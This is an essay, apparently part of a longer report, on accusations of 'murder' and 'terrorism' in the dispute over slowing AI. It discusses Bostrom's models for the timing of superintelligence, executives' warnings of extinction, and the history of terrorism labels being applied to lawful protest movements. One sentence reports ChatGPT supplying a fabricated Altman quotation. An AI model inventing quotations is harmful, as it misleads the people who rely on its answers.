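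His first model assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the chance that superintelligence kills everyone is *x*, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true when *x* is below about 97%.

The 97% comes from comparing an immediate launch with never launching, so it doesn't prove that no pause is justified, though an accelerationist could easily quote it that way. Bostrom uses a different model to decide how long to wait. In its simplest version, people die at a constant rate *m* before superintelligence and at a much lower rate *n* afterwards, while safety work reduces the risk *p* at a steady rate *r*. Waiting is worthwhile as long as *p*(*m* + *r*) is greater than *m* − *n*.

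Bostrom sets *m* at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and *n* at 1/1,400. If the risk starts at 10% and safety work cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, the best choice under his formula is to launch at once. If the risk starts at 20%, the best choice is to wait about eight months.

These answers depend heavily on the death rate. The 170,000 daily deaths that Bostrom cites amount to less than 0.8% of the population a year, under a third of the 2.5% in his model. A constant 2.5% rate gives the right average lifetime but puts far too many of the deaths in the first few years, so it overstates how deadly a short delay would be. With a more realistic rate of 0.8%, the same formula gives an optimal wait of about four years when the risk starts at 10%, and roughly ten years when it starts at 20%.

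In Bostrom's more elaborate models, safety work may go fastest once researchers have a finished system to study. The best course in these models is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it fully. He adds that people who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from an early launch. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, called the position abhorrent and said that the race to superintelligence threatened his chances of reaching 65.

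Bostrom doesn't claim to have settled what governments should do. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he warned readers that it left out other important factors. He also lists a dozen or so ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong, including that some campaigners "become radicalized or violent". The accusers make the same causal claim, but Bostrom presents it as a possibility. He argues that people will die because of delay and that agitating for delay may lead to violence, but he doesn't call anyone a murderer or a terrorist.

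### Whether "a form of murder" passes the accusers' test

Andreessen was more careful than his critics usually admit. He writes that techno-optimists' enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He proposes to explain to people who hold those ideas that their fears are unwarranted, and invites everyone to join him. He does not accuse any campaigner or official by name. Stop AI's founders were less careful when they accused OpenAI's executives of attempted murder and said its staff wanted people dead.

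But the manifesto makes an accusation much like that last one. Andreessen describes deceleration as part of a "nihilistic wish", fashionable among elites, for fewer people and "more suffering and death". He also lists "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the names of a sixty-year campaign "against technology and against life". People who want AI to slow down mostly say they want to prevent deaths. They may be wrong about how to do it, but Andreessen offers no evidence that they want anyone to suffer.

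"Murder" is as inaccurate here as it was when Stop AI used it. A campaigner who persuades a government to postpone an invention has not killed anybody. By Andreessen's reasoning, a politician who voted to cut a cancer research budget would be a murderer too.

Critics could make the manifesto sound more violent than it is. Andreessen wants to discard the precautionary principle "with extreme prejudice", which in spy films means killing, and he quotes an old manifesto that calls for technology to be a "violent assault on the forces of the unknown". His targets are a principle and the unknown, so quoting these lines as threats against people would be as unfair as saying that Yudkowsky wants to nuke data centres.

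Other accelerationists have made more personal attacks. Abrams notes that the investor Peter Thiel gave lectures in 2025 warning of a "luddite antichrist". The Washington Post obtained recordings and reported that Thiel named Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples. During the fight over OpenAI's board in 2023, the "Beff Jezos" account summarised its opponents' plan as "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt.", according to Lichtenberg. Likening a living person to the Antichrist is much closer to the demonisation that Amman and Meloy describe than calling someone a conspirator, which is ordinary political abuse.

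Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has argued that only people who fear extinction from AI habitually call their opponents murderers and traitors, according to The AI Daily Brief's *AI Populism Turns Violent* (2026). Ball has received such abuse and has good reason to resent it. But accelerationists use the word "murder" too, as the manifesto shows. They could adopt Mowshowitz's rule against calling opponents murderers without giving up any of their arguments about medicine.

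No attack in this dispute appears to have been linked to the claim that delaying AI is murder. The known targets have been an AI executive, an AI company's office, data centres, and people or services that support the industry. The accusers can fairly point to this difference between the two sides.

It is less reassuring about the words themselves. There have been too few attacks of any kind to compare the effects of two slogans. People who want faster AI have also been getting it, so they have had little reason to despair. If governments imposed a worldwide ban and patients with incurable diseases came to believe that named officials were killing them, Andreessen's accusation would be much more dangerous than it was in 2023.

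According to The AI Daily Brief's paraphrase, Andreessen said after the firebombing that people who preach for an "apocalypse cult" are morally and legally responsible for their followers' violence. The legal claim is wrong in the United States unless the preachers incited or helped commit the crime. The moral claim would also apply to Andreessen if a reader of the manifesto attacked a regulator. He could avoid that only by insisting that techno-optimism isn't an apocalypse cult, but then the rule covers his opponents because he has chosen to call them one.

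### What the company leaders said

Elon Musk said of AI in 2014 that "we are summoning the demon". In a 2015 blog post, which Platformer recalled after the attack, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". At a conference that year, he said AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The line sounds like a joke, and Capital Brief called it ill-advised if it was one.

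In 2023 Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction. That year Altman also told an interviewer that the bad case was "lights-out for all of us". Such remarks are worth checking before quoting them, because false versions are easy to get. When a Gizmodo writer asked ChatGPT for Altman's warnings on Joe Rogan's podcast, it supplied a "lights-out" quotation that is not in the transcript.

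The warnings continued as the technology improved. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and Amodei has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which includes outcomes short of extinction. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment, and that "most people could die".

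Christiano's forecast has the same structure as the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, though he is less certain of the outcome. Wright (2026) reports in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* that Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser who blamed "the doomers", described the attack in another post as "the logical outcome" of the book's title. If predicting mass death from superintelligence leads logically to firebombs, Krishnan should have the same complaint about Christiano, a director of the company whose chief executive was attacked.

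The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that X users answered Krishnan by pointing out that AI executives had often said the same things. Gizmodo wrote of the executives that "they were the doomers". The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* also argued that the industry's own messages had contributed to the backlash. *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (Angelo, 2026) reported that OpenAI's Chris Lehane partly accepted this kind of criticism. He wanted companies to explain the benefits better, which is not an admission that their warnings had endangered anyone.

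If warnings of extinction make attacks more likely, they do so whoever gives them, so the campaigners and the executives may share the blame. The executives' own warnings therefore don't excuse the campaigners, but they do weaken any accusation that covers only one group. The executives' audiences are much larger than those of any protest group, so if each listener were equally likely to turn violent after hearing either group's warnings, the executives' warnings would have added more to the total risk.

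Some critics think the executives' warnings were partly meant to advertise how powerful their products were. Altman's remarks in 2015 came before OpenAI existed, so they can't have been advertisements for ChatGPT, though later warnings may have had mixed motives. Executives who knowingly inflated the danger to impress investors would be more to blame for any panic than campaigners who believed what they said. They still wouldn't meet James Angove's definition of stochastic terrorism, because their warnings didn't demonise anyone else.

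In September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies went beyond warnings and called for a slowdown. Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reported that Amodei published a 3,800-word essay arguing that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve AI's capabilities, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed the same day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, wrote that the four biggest labs had taken nine hours to set aside years of feuds. President Donald Trump blamed exaggerated concerns on "very negative forces", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. If any deceleration of AI is a form of murder, these four men were advocating murder. Few people would say they were, which suggests that "murder" was never a serious description of what people who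 want to slow AI are proposing.

### Probabilities and certainty

The executives' defenders can reply that giving a probability differs from announcing that everybody will die. According to The AI Daily Brief, Ball thinks certainty is what makes arguments about extinction prone to stir up violence. This is plausible, since people who are sure they will die have less to lose than people who hear of a 10% risk, who can expect to survive and may leave the problem to experts.

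The difference is smaller than it looks, for two reasons. The first is that the numbers sound different to people outside the field. Axios compares them to Boeing's head of safety saying that its next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company doesn't know how to prevent it. Researchers may use 10% to express enormous uncertainty, but passengers who heard that figure would want to get off the plane.

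The other concerns the accusers' own argument. If Jordan Schachtel's utilitarian case for violence were valid, it wouldn't require certain extinction. A 10% chance of losing 8.2 billion people is an expected loss of 820 million, which would also give a utilitarian a strong reason to kill. Accusers who think the measured warnings are harmless must therefore believe that listeners respond more to tone and hope than to expected deaths. That is probably true, but it undermines the claim that violence follows logically from the campaigners' beliefs.

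Whether a warning is conditional may matter as much as the stated probability of disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares make a conditional forecast and ask readers to help prevent it. Altman's line about the end of the world was unconditional and gave listeners no way to help prevent it. Any experiment on whether warnings make people approve of violence should therefore vary the probability and the condition separately.

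### Telling people that nothing can stop it

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage's criticism of executives who present AI as unstoppable applies even when they never mention extinction. He calls such talk "AI evangelism", The National reports, and said of the industry's language, "You are inflaming some of the grievances". Americans have adopted AI far faster than they adopted the car, the telephone or the internet, so they have had little time to adjust, and many fear for their jobs.

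The executives have given people plenty of reasons to worry about work. Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. The AI Daily Brief cites a paper in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* that found that the expectation of economic decline drives political violence more than present poverty or inequality does. If that finding applies here, a young graduate who expects never to have a career may be more prone to violence than someone who has always been poor.

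This doesn't prove that evangelism leads to attacks. Veilleux-Lepage describes a mechanism but hasn't measured its effect, and the same is true of Weiss-Blatt's argument blaming warnings of extinction. One advantage of his argument is that it could also explain attacks over local data centres, such as the shooting at Ron Gibson's house.

Executives' statements can also encourage the "last resort" thinking that makes some campaigners' statements risky. A campaigner who says that no government will ever act and an executive who says that nothing can stop AI both tell listeners that lawful opposition is pointless. The executive is more believable because he is building it. Wright makes a similar point about money, noting that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $50 million to a political fund that opposes AI regulation. He doesn't hold Brockman or Yudkowsky morally responsible for the firebombing.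 But he sees no reason to think Yudkowsky's arguments influenced the attacker more than the impression that rich people were denying those arguments a fair hearing.

Abrams wants executives to be open about the risks but avoid "doomerism", and quotes Amodei's call for a sober, fact-based discussion. But Amodei also wrote in January 2026 that "humanity needs to wake up", and it is hard to say whether that counts as openness or doomerism. An executive who expects mass unemployment or worse shouldn't hide it to keep people calm.

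The claim of inevitability is easier to give up, because it is about what governments and companies will choose to do, and the people making it are among those choosing. Veilleux-Lepage complained that technology executives too often treat regulation as a concession to extremists. He defended New York's temporary halt to building data centres because officials would study the effects on water and the environment and publish their findings. People who can read such a study and see who must act on it know where to take a complaint.

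## How terrorism labels have been used against lawful campaigners

Calling a movement terrorist can do it a lot of damage even if no court agrees. Police may open files on members who have committed no crime, legislators may create special offences, and donors may leave. This happened to American animal-rights and environmental campaigners in the 2000s, when a small number of activists were setting fires. Since late 2025, American police and intelligence officials have written about opponents of AI in similar terms. There is little evidence so far that this has silenced anyone.

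### From the label to the missing members

The US State Department can list a foreign organisation as terrorist, and anyone who then knowingly gives it money or help commits a crime. No statute lets the government do the same to a purely domestic group. Congress defined "domestic terrorism" in 2001 as crimes dangerous to human life that seem intended to coerce the public or the government, but did not create a separate offence of that name. The label therefore affects American protest movements mostly indirectly.

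A terrorism label first changes who investigates. Local police would normally handle a broken window at a laboratory. If officials class the damage as terrorism, FBI counterterrorism agents may take over, using informers and databases that agencies share nationwide. These agents look for the network behind a crime, so they take an interest in people who merely went to the same meetings as the suspects.

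Companies that have been attacked often then ask for a special offence, and legislators who want to look firm on terrorism create one, although arson, threats and stalking are already crimes. Judges can also impose longer sentences under a "terrorism enhancement" in the federal sentencing guidelines, which applies to certain crimes meant to influence or retaliate against the government.

A terrorism label can drive away a group's donors and members without any official decision. A foundation's lawyer can advise against a grant without proof that the label is accurate. A teacher who would have signed a petition may worry that it will come up in the next background check. People with careers to protect probably leave first, which can make a movement more extreme on average even if nobody in it changes their mind. If a group has 90 moderates and 10 hard-liners, and half the moderates leave,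 the hard-liners' share rises from 10% to about 18% (10 of 55).

### The fires behind the word "ecoterrorism"

Ron Arnold, who campaigned for industries that environmentalists opposed, popularised the term "eco-terrorism" in a 1983 magazine article. In May 2005, John Lewis, a senior FBI counterterrorism official, told a Senate committee that extremists in the animal-rights and environmental movements were the country's leading domestic terrorism threat. He said this only ten years after the Oklahoma City bombing, when environmental saboteurs had killed nobody.

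The Animal Liberation Front and the Earth Liberation Front had no membership lists or headquarters, and anyone who attacked a suitable target could claim to belong. In 1998, Earth Liberation Front members burned buildings at the Vail ski resort in Colorado, causing $12 million in damage, according to HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism*. The two groups caused nearly $43 million in damage over six years. HSToday describes them as careful to be nonviolent, but that is a generous description of arsonists, because a fire can trap a cleaner or kill a firefighter. In August 2008, somebody firebombed the home of a biologist in Santa Cruz, California, and the family, including two small children, escaped from an upstairs window.

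The number of attacks depends heavily on what counts as an attack. Lewis told the senators that extremists had claimed more than 1,200 criminal incidents between 1990 and mid-2004. HSToday reports just over 189 acts of vandalism and arson by the two groups in more than thirty years. Both may be honest counts, but the larger one makes a much stronger case for a new law.

The FBI's main investigation, Operation Backfire, caught many of the arsonists. In 2007 a federal judge in Oregon sentenced ten people who had pleaded guilty to serious crimes to between about three and thirteen years, applying the terrorism enhancement to some of them. Activists called the wider crackdown the "Green Scare", after the Red Scares against supposed communists, because they thought the government was using the arsons to frighten people who had nothing to do with them. Activists mostly use the name for the investigations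 and prosecutions of the 2000s, though HSToday dates the Green Scare to the 1990s.

### The SHAC 7

The defendants in the best-known Green Scare prosecution ran a campaign and a website. Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) began in Britain in 1999 to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, a company that tested products on animals in Britain and New Jersey. SHAC's organisers realised that Huntingdon could survive protests at its gates, but its insurers, bankers and customers had little reason to put up with protests.

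SHAC's American branch published the names, home addresses and phone numbers of people who worked for these companies, and sometimes details about their children. Supporters protested outside their houses at night. Unidentified people also smashed windows, vandalised cars and set off smoke bombs in office buildings in Seattle. Someone emailed a woman who worked for Huntingdon's insurance broker and asked how she would feel if her young son were cut open. In Britain, masked men beat Huntingdon's managing director with wooden clubs in 2001. In 2003 someone bombed two Californian companies with alleged links to Huntingdon, though nobody was hurt.

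Federal prosecutors charged seven people in 2004, later dropped the charges against one, and tried the other six and the organisation. The main charge was conspiracy to violate the Animal Enterprise Protection Act of 1992, which made it a crime to physically disrupt an animal business. Some defendants also faced charges of stalking across state lines and of conspiring to harass people by telephone. Prosecutors did not accuse the six of breaking the windows or planting the bombs. A New Jersey jury convicted the defendants in March 2006.

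| Defendant | Prison sentence |
|---|---|
| Kevin Kjonaas | 6 years |
| Lauren Gazzola | 4 years and 4 months |
| Jacob Conroy | 4 years |
| Joshua Harper | 3 years |
| Andrew Stepanian | 3 years |
| Darius Fullmer | 1 year and 1 day |

The judge also ordered them to pay about $1 million in restitution. Stepanian spent the last months of his sentence in a special unit that closely restricted prisoners' contact with the outside world and held many men convicted of terrorism offences.

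The federal appeals court for New Jersey upheld the convictions in *United States v. Fullmer* (2009), using the ordinary tests for incitement and true threats. It found that the First Amendment protected much of what SHAC had published, including praise for past crimes. But SHAC had also published posts organising "virtual sit-ins", in which supporters overloaded a company's computers at a set time. The court treated those posts as incitement because SHAC was telling people to break the law and when to start.

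The court also found that some of the defendants had made true threats. SHAC had reprinted a list of violent tactics and added, "Now don't go getting any funny ideas!" It publicised what had happened to earlier targets while naming new ones, and the judges compared this to the "wanted" posters of abortion doctors. Harper had given speeches explaining and defending illegal tactics. The judges wrote that punishing him for the speeches alone would have been unconstitutional, but that a jury could use them as evidence that he had joined the conspiracy.

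That last point is the most worrying part of the decision for campaigners, because a speech that is legal in itself can help convict the speaker of conspiring with people who commit crimes. An author who has never worked with such people has much less to worry about. An AI campaign would come close to SHAC's if it published executives' home addresses, celebrated attacks on executives it had already named and told supporters when to jam a company's network. Forecasting extinction or calling for a treaty does not resemble this conduct.

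British prosecutors charged SHAC's founders under ordinary criminal law, with conspiracy to blackmail rather than terrorism, citing hoax bombs and false accusations of child abuse. In 2009 a court sentenced one of them to eleven years, longer than any sentence in the American case.

### The 2006 Act

The SHAC defendants were convicted under the 1992 Animal Enterprise Protection Act. People often name the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act instead, but Congress passed that law eight months after the verdict. The new law replaced "protection" with "terrorism" in the title and closed what the industry saw as gaps in the old one. The old offence covered physical disruption of an animal enterprise, while the new one covers damaging property or making threats in order to interfere with an enterprise, even when the target is only connected with it, as an insurer is.

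A person can break this law without endangering anyone's life. Two men who released about 2,000 mink from an Illinois fur farm pleaded guilty under it after arguing that Congress had no legitimate reason to label such an act terrorism. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2017.

The law also exempts peaceful protest protected by the First Amendment, and it doesn't count lost profits from a lawful boycott as damage. These limits offer some protection. In 2009 prosecutors charged four Californians under the Act over protests at researchers' homes. A judge dismissed the charges the next year because the indictment did not explain what each was accused of doing, but by then the four had been terrorism defendants for more than a year.

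Five activists, including Gazzola, later asked the courts to strike the law down, saying that fear of prosecution had kept them from lawful protest. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2014, finding their fear unreasonable because the government had said it would not prosecute what they wanted to do. This is a sensible rule for deciding who may sue, but people may still keep quiet out of a fear that a judge would find unreasonable.

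The best official evidence on the treatment of lawful groups is a 2010 report by the Justice Department's inspector general on FBI investigations of Greenpeace, People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals and others. The inspector general rejected the claim that agents had chosen their targets for their beliefs, but found that agents had opened some investigations on weak grounds and kept them going without adequate reason. The FBI had also classified some cases of nonviolent civil disobedience as "acts of terrorism", which put the people involved on a watch list while the investigation lasted. The classification could have this effect even if nobody at the FBI disliked environmentalists.

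### Extinction Rebellion in a British police guide

In November 2019, counterterrorism police in south-east England produced a guide to help teachers and others spot young people at risk of extremism. It listed Extinction Rebellion, a climate group that blocks roads and expects its members to be arrested, in the same document as a banned neo-Nazi organisation and a banned Islamist one. The guide advised readers to watch for people who spoke in strong or emotional terms about climate change or pollution. Readers could then consider referring those people to Prevent, the government's programme for people who might be drawn into terrorism.

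The Guardian revealed the guide in January 2020. Police withdrew it and admitted that listing the group had been an error of judgement. A week later the newspaper published another counterterrorism document, which showed the symbols of Greenpeace and other lawful groups. Police replied that the document was meant to help officers recognise symbols and that it described many of the groups as being of no counterterrorism interest.

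Extinction Rebellion closely resembles the AI campaigns in one way, in that some of its leaders forecast billions of deaths, which went well beyond what most climate scientists would support. The police could reasonably have planned for blocked roads. But the guide asked teachers to treat strong feelings about a forecast as a possible sign of danger, even though any teenager who believed the forecast would be likely to have such feelings.

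### "Anti-tech extremism" in American police reports

WIRED obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports by the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and "fusion centres", where local, state and federal officers share intelligence. Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into...* summarises what WIRED found in May 2026. New York police intelligence analysts wrote that AI might create a "chaotic atmosphere" within five years, which could fuel large protests that "devolve into civil unrest and anti-tech violent extremist activity". WIRED could not find the term "anti-tech violent extremism" in any public report by either federal agency, so the category seems to be new.

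The New York analysts mentioned Ziz LaSota, whose followers have links to several deaths. Police have good reason to study a group like that, but several fusion centres were also tracking town halls and budget meetings where residents complained about data centres. The FBI told Gizmodo that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and other federal crimes. Homeland Security did not immediately reply.

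One of the bulletins is public because Sledge and Biddle (2026) published it in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*. The Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion centre inside the Philadelphia police department, wrote it in December 2025, four months before the attack on Altman's home. The centre thought domestic violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centres in the region. It had found posts by people who wanted to burn data centres down, and by others who talked of visiting them with explosives.

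Philadelphia police admitted in the bulletin that they had "a lack of specific information on plans" to attack any local site and only "medium confidence" in the threat, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could...* (2026). This is a fair way to report uncertain intelligence. But the bulletin also lists "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk from violent extremists. The First Amendment protects lawful protest, so by this standard a noisy but legal demonstration counts as evidence of a possible terrorist threat.

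Sergeant Eric Gripp, a police spokesperson, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that such reports give officers "situational awareness" and are not meant to treat protected speech as criminal. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in the city, called the bulletin an attempt to "demonize community opposition". Gripp may be right about the purpose, but other agencies received the bulletin through a national network, and an officer in another state would have read it without his explanation. Sledge and Biddle note that Pennsylvania's governor apologised in 2010 because the state's homeland security office had paid a private firm for reports on groups that included opponents of fracking.

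The paper also counted references to the anti-machine war in *Dune* among the worrying posts. This has some basis, since Daniel Moreno-Gama called himself "Butlerian Jihadist" after that war, but it is a very poor way to find an attacker. If 20 million people complain about AI online and ten of them will attack someone, a sign that correctly flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else would still flag about 200,000 harmless people. Roughly one flagged person in 22,000 would be dangerous.

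### The White House and the foreign-agent law

In September 2025 President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), ordering the FBI's terrorism task forces to investigate political violence and the people who organise and pay for it, and asking the tax authorities to look at charities that fund it. The memorandum does not mention AI, but it lists beliefs that supposedly unite violent people, including "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity". *AI Makes Surveillance Simple* (2026) quotes this list. Its publisher, Restore the Fourth, which campaigns against government surveillance, reads the list as a description of new targets.

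An AI campaigner could easily fall under "anti-capitalism", since these campaigners complain that companies are endangering everyone for profit. The Philadelphia bulletin had already cited an "anti-capitalist blog". Nobody has shown that agents have used NSPM-7 against an AI safety group, but some police have stretched its ideas to cover other groups. *How Local Cops Are Running With Trump's NSPM-7 Attacks on Antifa* (Sledge, 2026) reports that local officers accused a legal-assistance group of belonging to a vast antifa conspiracy. Senator Joseph McCarthy had targeted the same group during the Red Scare of the 1950s.

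In September 2026 Trump posted that those who say AI will destroy the world are "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause", and that only China was happy about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”* (Klippenstein, 2026) connects these posts to a Justice Department warning from the same week, which told people to register with the government if their public activities, including demonstrations, further a foreign power's goals.

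The connection is an inference, because the department did not name any AI protest. But in June Senator Tom Cotton had asked the department to investigate foreign influence on opposition to AI infrastructure and to explain why nobody had been charged. The warning rests on the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which covers only people who act at the request or under the direction or control of a foreign government or other foreign principal. A farmer who opposes a data centre isn't China's agent merely because the Chinese government might welcome the opposition. The public should know if Beijing is secretly paying for a campaign, but proving it requires evidence of payments and instructions, which a campaigner's opinions can't provide.

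### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI put pressure on some of its critics in 2025, though it didn't call them terrorists. Elon Musk was suing the company over its plan to become a more conventional business, and OpenAI suspected that he was behind some of the nonprofits that also opposed the plan. According to NBC News, its lawyers sent at least seven nonprofits subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony. The recipients included the Future of Life Institute, Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, and The Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies.

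That October, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena at dinnertime. Its demands included private messages about a California AI safety bill that Encode supported and OpenAI had tried to weaken. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted records of his group's funding and its conversations with journalists and politicians about OpenAI's restructuring.

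Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that because Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, it was reasonable to ask who was paying for it. That is a good reason for OpenAI to have asked Encode about Musk, but a much weaker one for wanting messages about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that the affair "doesn't seem great" and worried that the company could become a frightening power.

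The subpoenas also led to one of the few concrete reports of harm to an AI safety group. Johnston said that insurers refused to cover the group against lawsuits over its publications, and that one of them cited the dispute with OpenAI. A group without this insurance has to think harder about everything it publishes. The example shows how a legal process can harm a small organisation long before any finding of wrongdoing, though it has nothing to do with terrorism.

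### What companies watch

*AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) describes a campaign to have the government designate AI as critical infrastructure, like dams and hospitals. The designation would let companies and federal agencies share more information, and unnamed sources told Boguslaw that its main effect would be more surveillance of critics. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which called for the designation in August 2026, gives technical reasons for it, such as attackers who corrupt training data and weaknesses that spread from one model to the many products built on it. None of these reasons requires monitoring protesters, but the designation's advocates can't control what information officials and companies would later share under it.

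In a separate article for The American Prospect, Boguslaw reports that Anthropic is building a system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. His evidence comes from job advertisements, a podcast interview with two Anthropic security managers and the company's remarks to newspapers. One advertised job is to "identify, assess, track, and investigate global threats", and the advertisement lists activism among those threats, between crime and hostile governments. Anthropic did not answer the magazine's questions, but it had told The Wall Street Journal in July that it follows "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process", and that this lets it notice when someone is becoming more dangerous.

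Some of what Boguslaw describes is harmless. In the podcast, a manager says that a monitoring service gave about an hour's warning that protesters had moved a demonstration earlier, so the security team took an executive into a hotel through a service entrance. The protesters lost only the chance to confront him. In another case, a man told Anthropic's chatbot Claude that he had bought a rifle and had the chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Anthropic reported him to the San Francisco police but would not show them the messages, citing its own policy. The man later said he had been joking. It would be negligent for a company to ignore a message like that, but it is hard to see how the police could judge the threat fairly without reading it.

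The word "activism" in the advertisement may be standard wording that corporate security teams copy from one job description to the next, but someone who took it literally would treat a lawful campaign as a threat to investigate. Another Anthropic advertisement, *Protective Intelligence Analyst*, is better because it focuses on behaviour. It asks for experience with TRAP-18, a checklist for assessing possible lone attackers developed by the forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy. The checklist's warning signs include preparing an attack or telling a third party about one, and the advertised job also involves weighing facts that make violence less likely.

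Other firms sell monitoring. The American Prospect (2026) quotes a March 2025 email in which the intelligence company RANE offered clients an analysis of "anti-technology sector sentiment". The topics included the role of conspiracy theories in hostility to the industry, and how more regulatory scrutiny might affect technology companies. Regulation is a risk to profits, and a client who buys one report on both regulators and hostile members of the public may come to see them as one problem.

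### Whether anyone has gone quiet

A chilling effect is hard to measure because it consists of things that people didn't say. Two studies from 2016 come closest. Jonathon Penney found that views of English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell suddenly, by 20% or more, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in June 2013. Some people apparently gave up lawful reading because they thought officials might be watching. In an experiment with about 250 people, Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of them that the government monitors the internet. The reminder made many of them less willing to express opinions they thought were unpopular.

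Neither study was about campaigners, who may be harder to deter than the average Wikipedia reader. The Wikipedia study can't rule out other reasons for the fall, and Stoycheff measured only what people said they would do. Together, the studies make it likely that surveillance silences some people, but they don't show how many would leave PauseAI after reading about a police bulletin.

There seems to be no published evidence that AI safety groups have lost members, donors or meetings with politicians because someone called them terrorists. The available evidence suggests that many others share their concerns, which makes the groups difficult to isolate. Activists protested in Times Square on 19 November 2026 against Anthropic's stock market flotation, and Boguslaw reads that month's elections as showing that most of the country is critical of AI. Leading AI executives had called for a slowdown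 in September. However, the people most likely to be deterred from campaigning, such as immigrants who could lose a visa and government employees who need a security clearance, would not be counted at a rally.

### The case for watching anyway

Police can't wait until an attack has begun. Most lone attackers tell somebody about their ideas beforehand. Moreno-Gama allegedly talked of "Luigi-ing" chief executives months before the firebombing, and an investigator would have been right to follow up that remark. In another case, The National reports that the Justice Department says opposition to AI data centres was among the motives for a foiled attack on a martial arts event at the White House in June 2026.

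Attacks on infrastructure can also do much more damage than a burnt gate. When Vulkangruppe burned power cables in Berlin in January 2026, it cut power to more than 45,000 homes and four hospitals, HSToday reports. Lubrano adds that researchers are targets as well as executives, though they attract less notice. Few researchers have bodyguards. In 2011, a Mexican group mailed bombs to nanotechnology scientists.

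Lubrano therefore wants possible victims to be better protected, and companies, universities and governments to share intelligence. But he lists fear of "AI-related existential risks" among the genuine concerns of law-abiding people, and says that groups calling for regulation should not be "mistaken for or treated as anti-technology extremists". He argues this on practical as well as moral grounds, since ignoring or repressing these people could deepen their grievances, and treating their opinions as a security threat would support the most radical groups' claim that the system can't be reformed.

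Lubrano's argument is plausible, but he doesn't measure the effect he predicts. Much like the campaigners' accusers, he makes a causal claim about how words and policies push unknown people towards violence, so anyone who demands data from them should demand it from him too. The moral reason doesn't depend on data, since people who have broken no law are entitled to be left alone even if watching them would do no harm.

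### How to tell protection from smearing

The cases above suggest some signs that officials or companies are trying to prevent an attack, and others that they are trying to discredit a movement. No single sign is decisive. For example, a bulletin may be badly written only because its author was in a hurry.

| What to ask | A sign of threat assessment | A sign of delegitimisation |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted the inquiry? | Talk of a target, a weapon or a plan | An opinion, or attendance at a public meeting |
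| Whom does it cover? | A person or a small group | "Critics", "doomers" or everyone with a certain belief |
| What would end it? | Evidence that the person is harmless | Nothing, because peaceful conduct counts as cover |
| Who receives the results? | People who can prevent an attack | Lobbyists, press officers or the public, before anyone has checked them |
| How are lawful members treated? | As possible witnesses who may want to help | As suspects, because of whom they know |
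| Does the rule apply to both sides? | Yes, including to threats against campaigners | No, only to one side's angry supporters |

The Philadelphia bulletin drew on posts about arson and explosives and acknowledged how limited its information was, but it treated disruptive lawful protest as a warning sign. Anthropic's report about the man with the rifle described a weapon and a named target, while its advertisement listing activism described neither. The British guide did badly on nearly every question, though the police deserve some credit for withdrawing it.

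How lawful members are treated matters for safety as well as fairness. In November 2025, Stop AI itself warned the police and the AI companies about its co-founder, Sam Kirchner. Campaigners who expect to be named in a terrorism bulletin will be slower to give such warnings.
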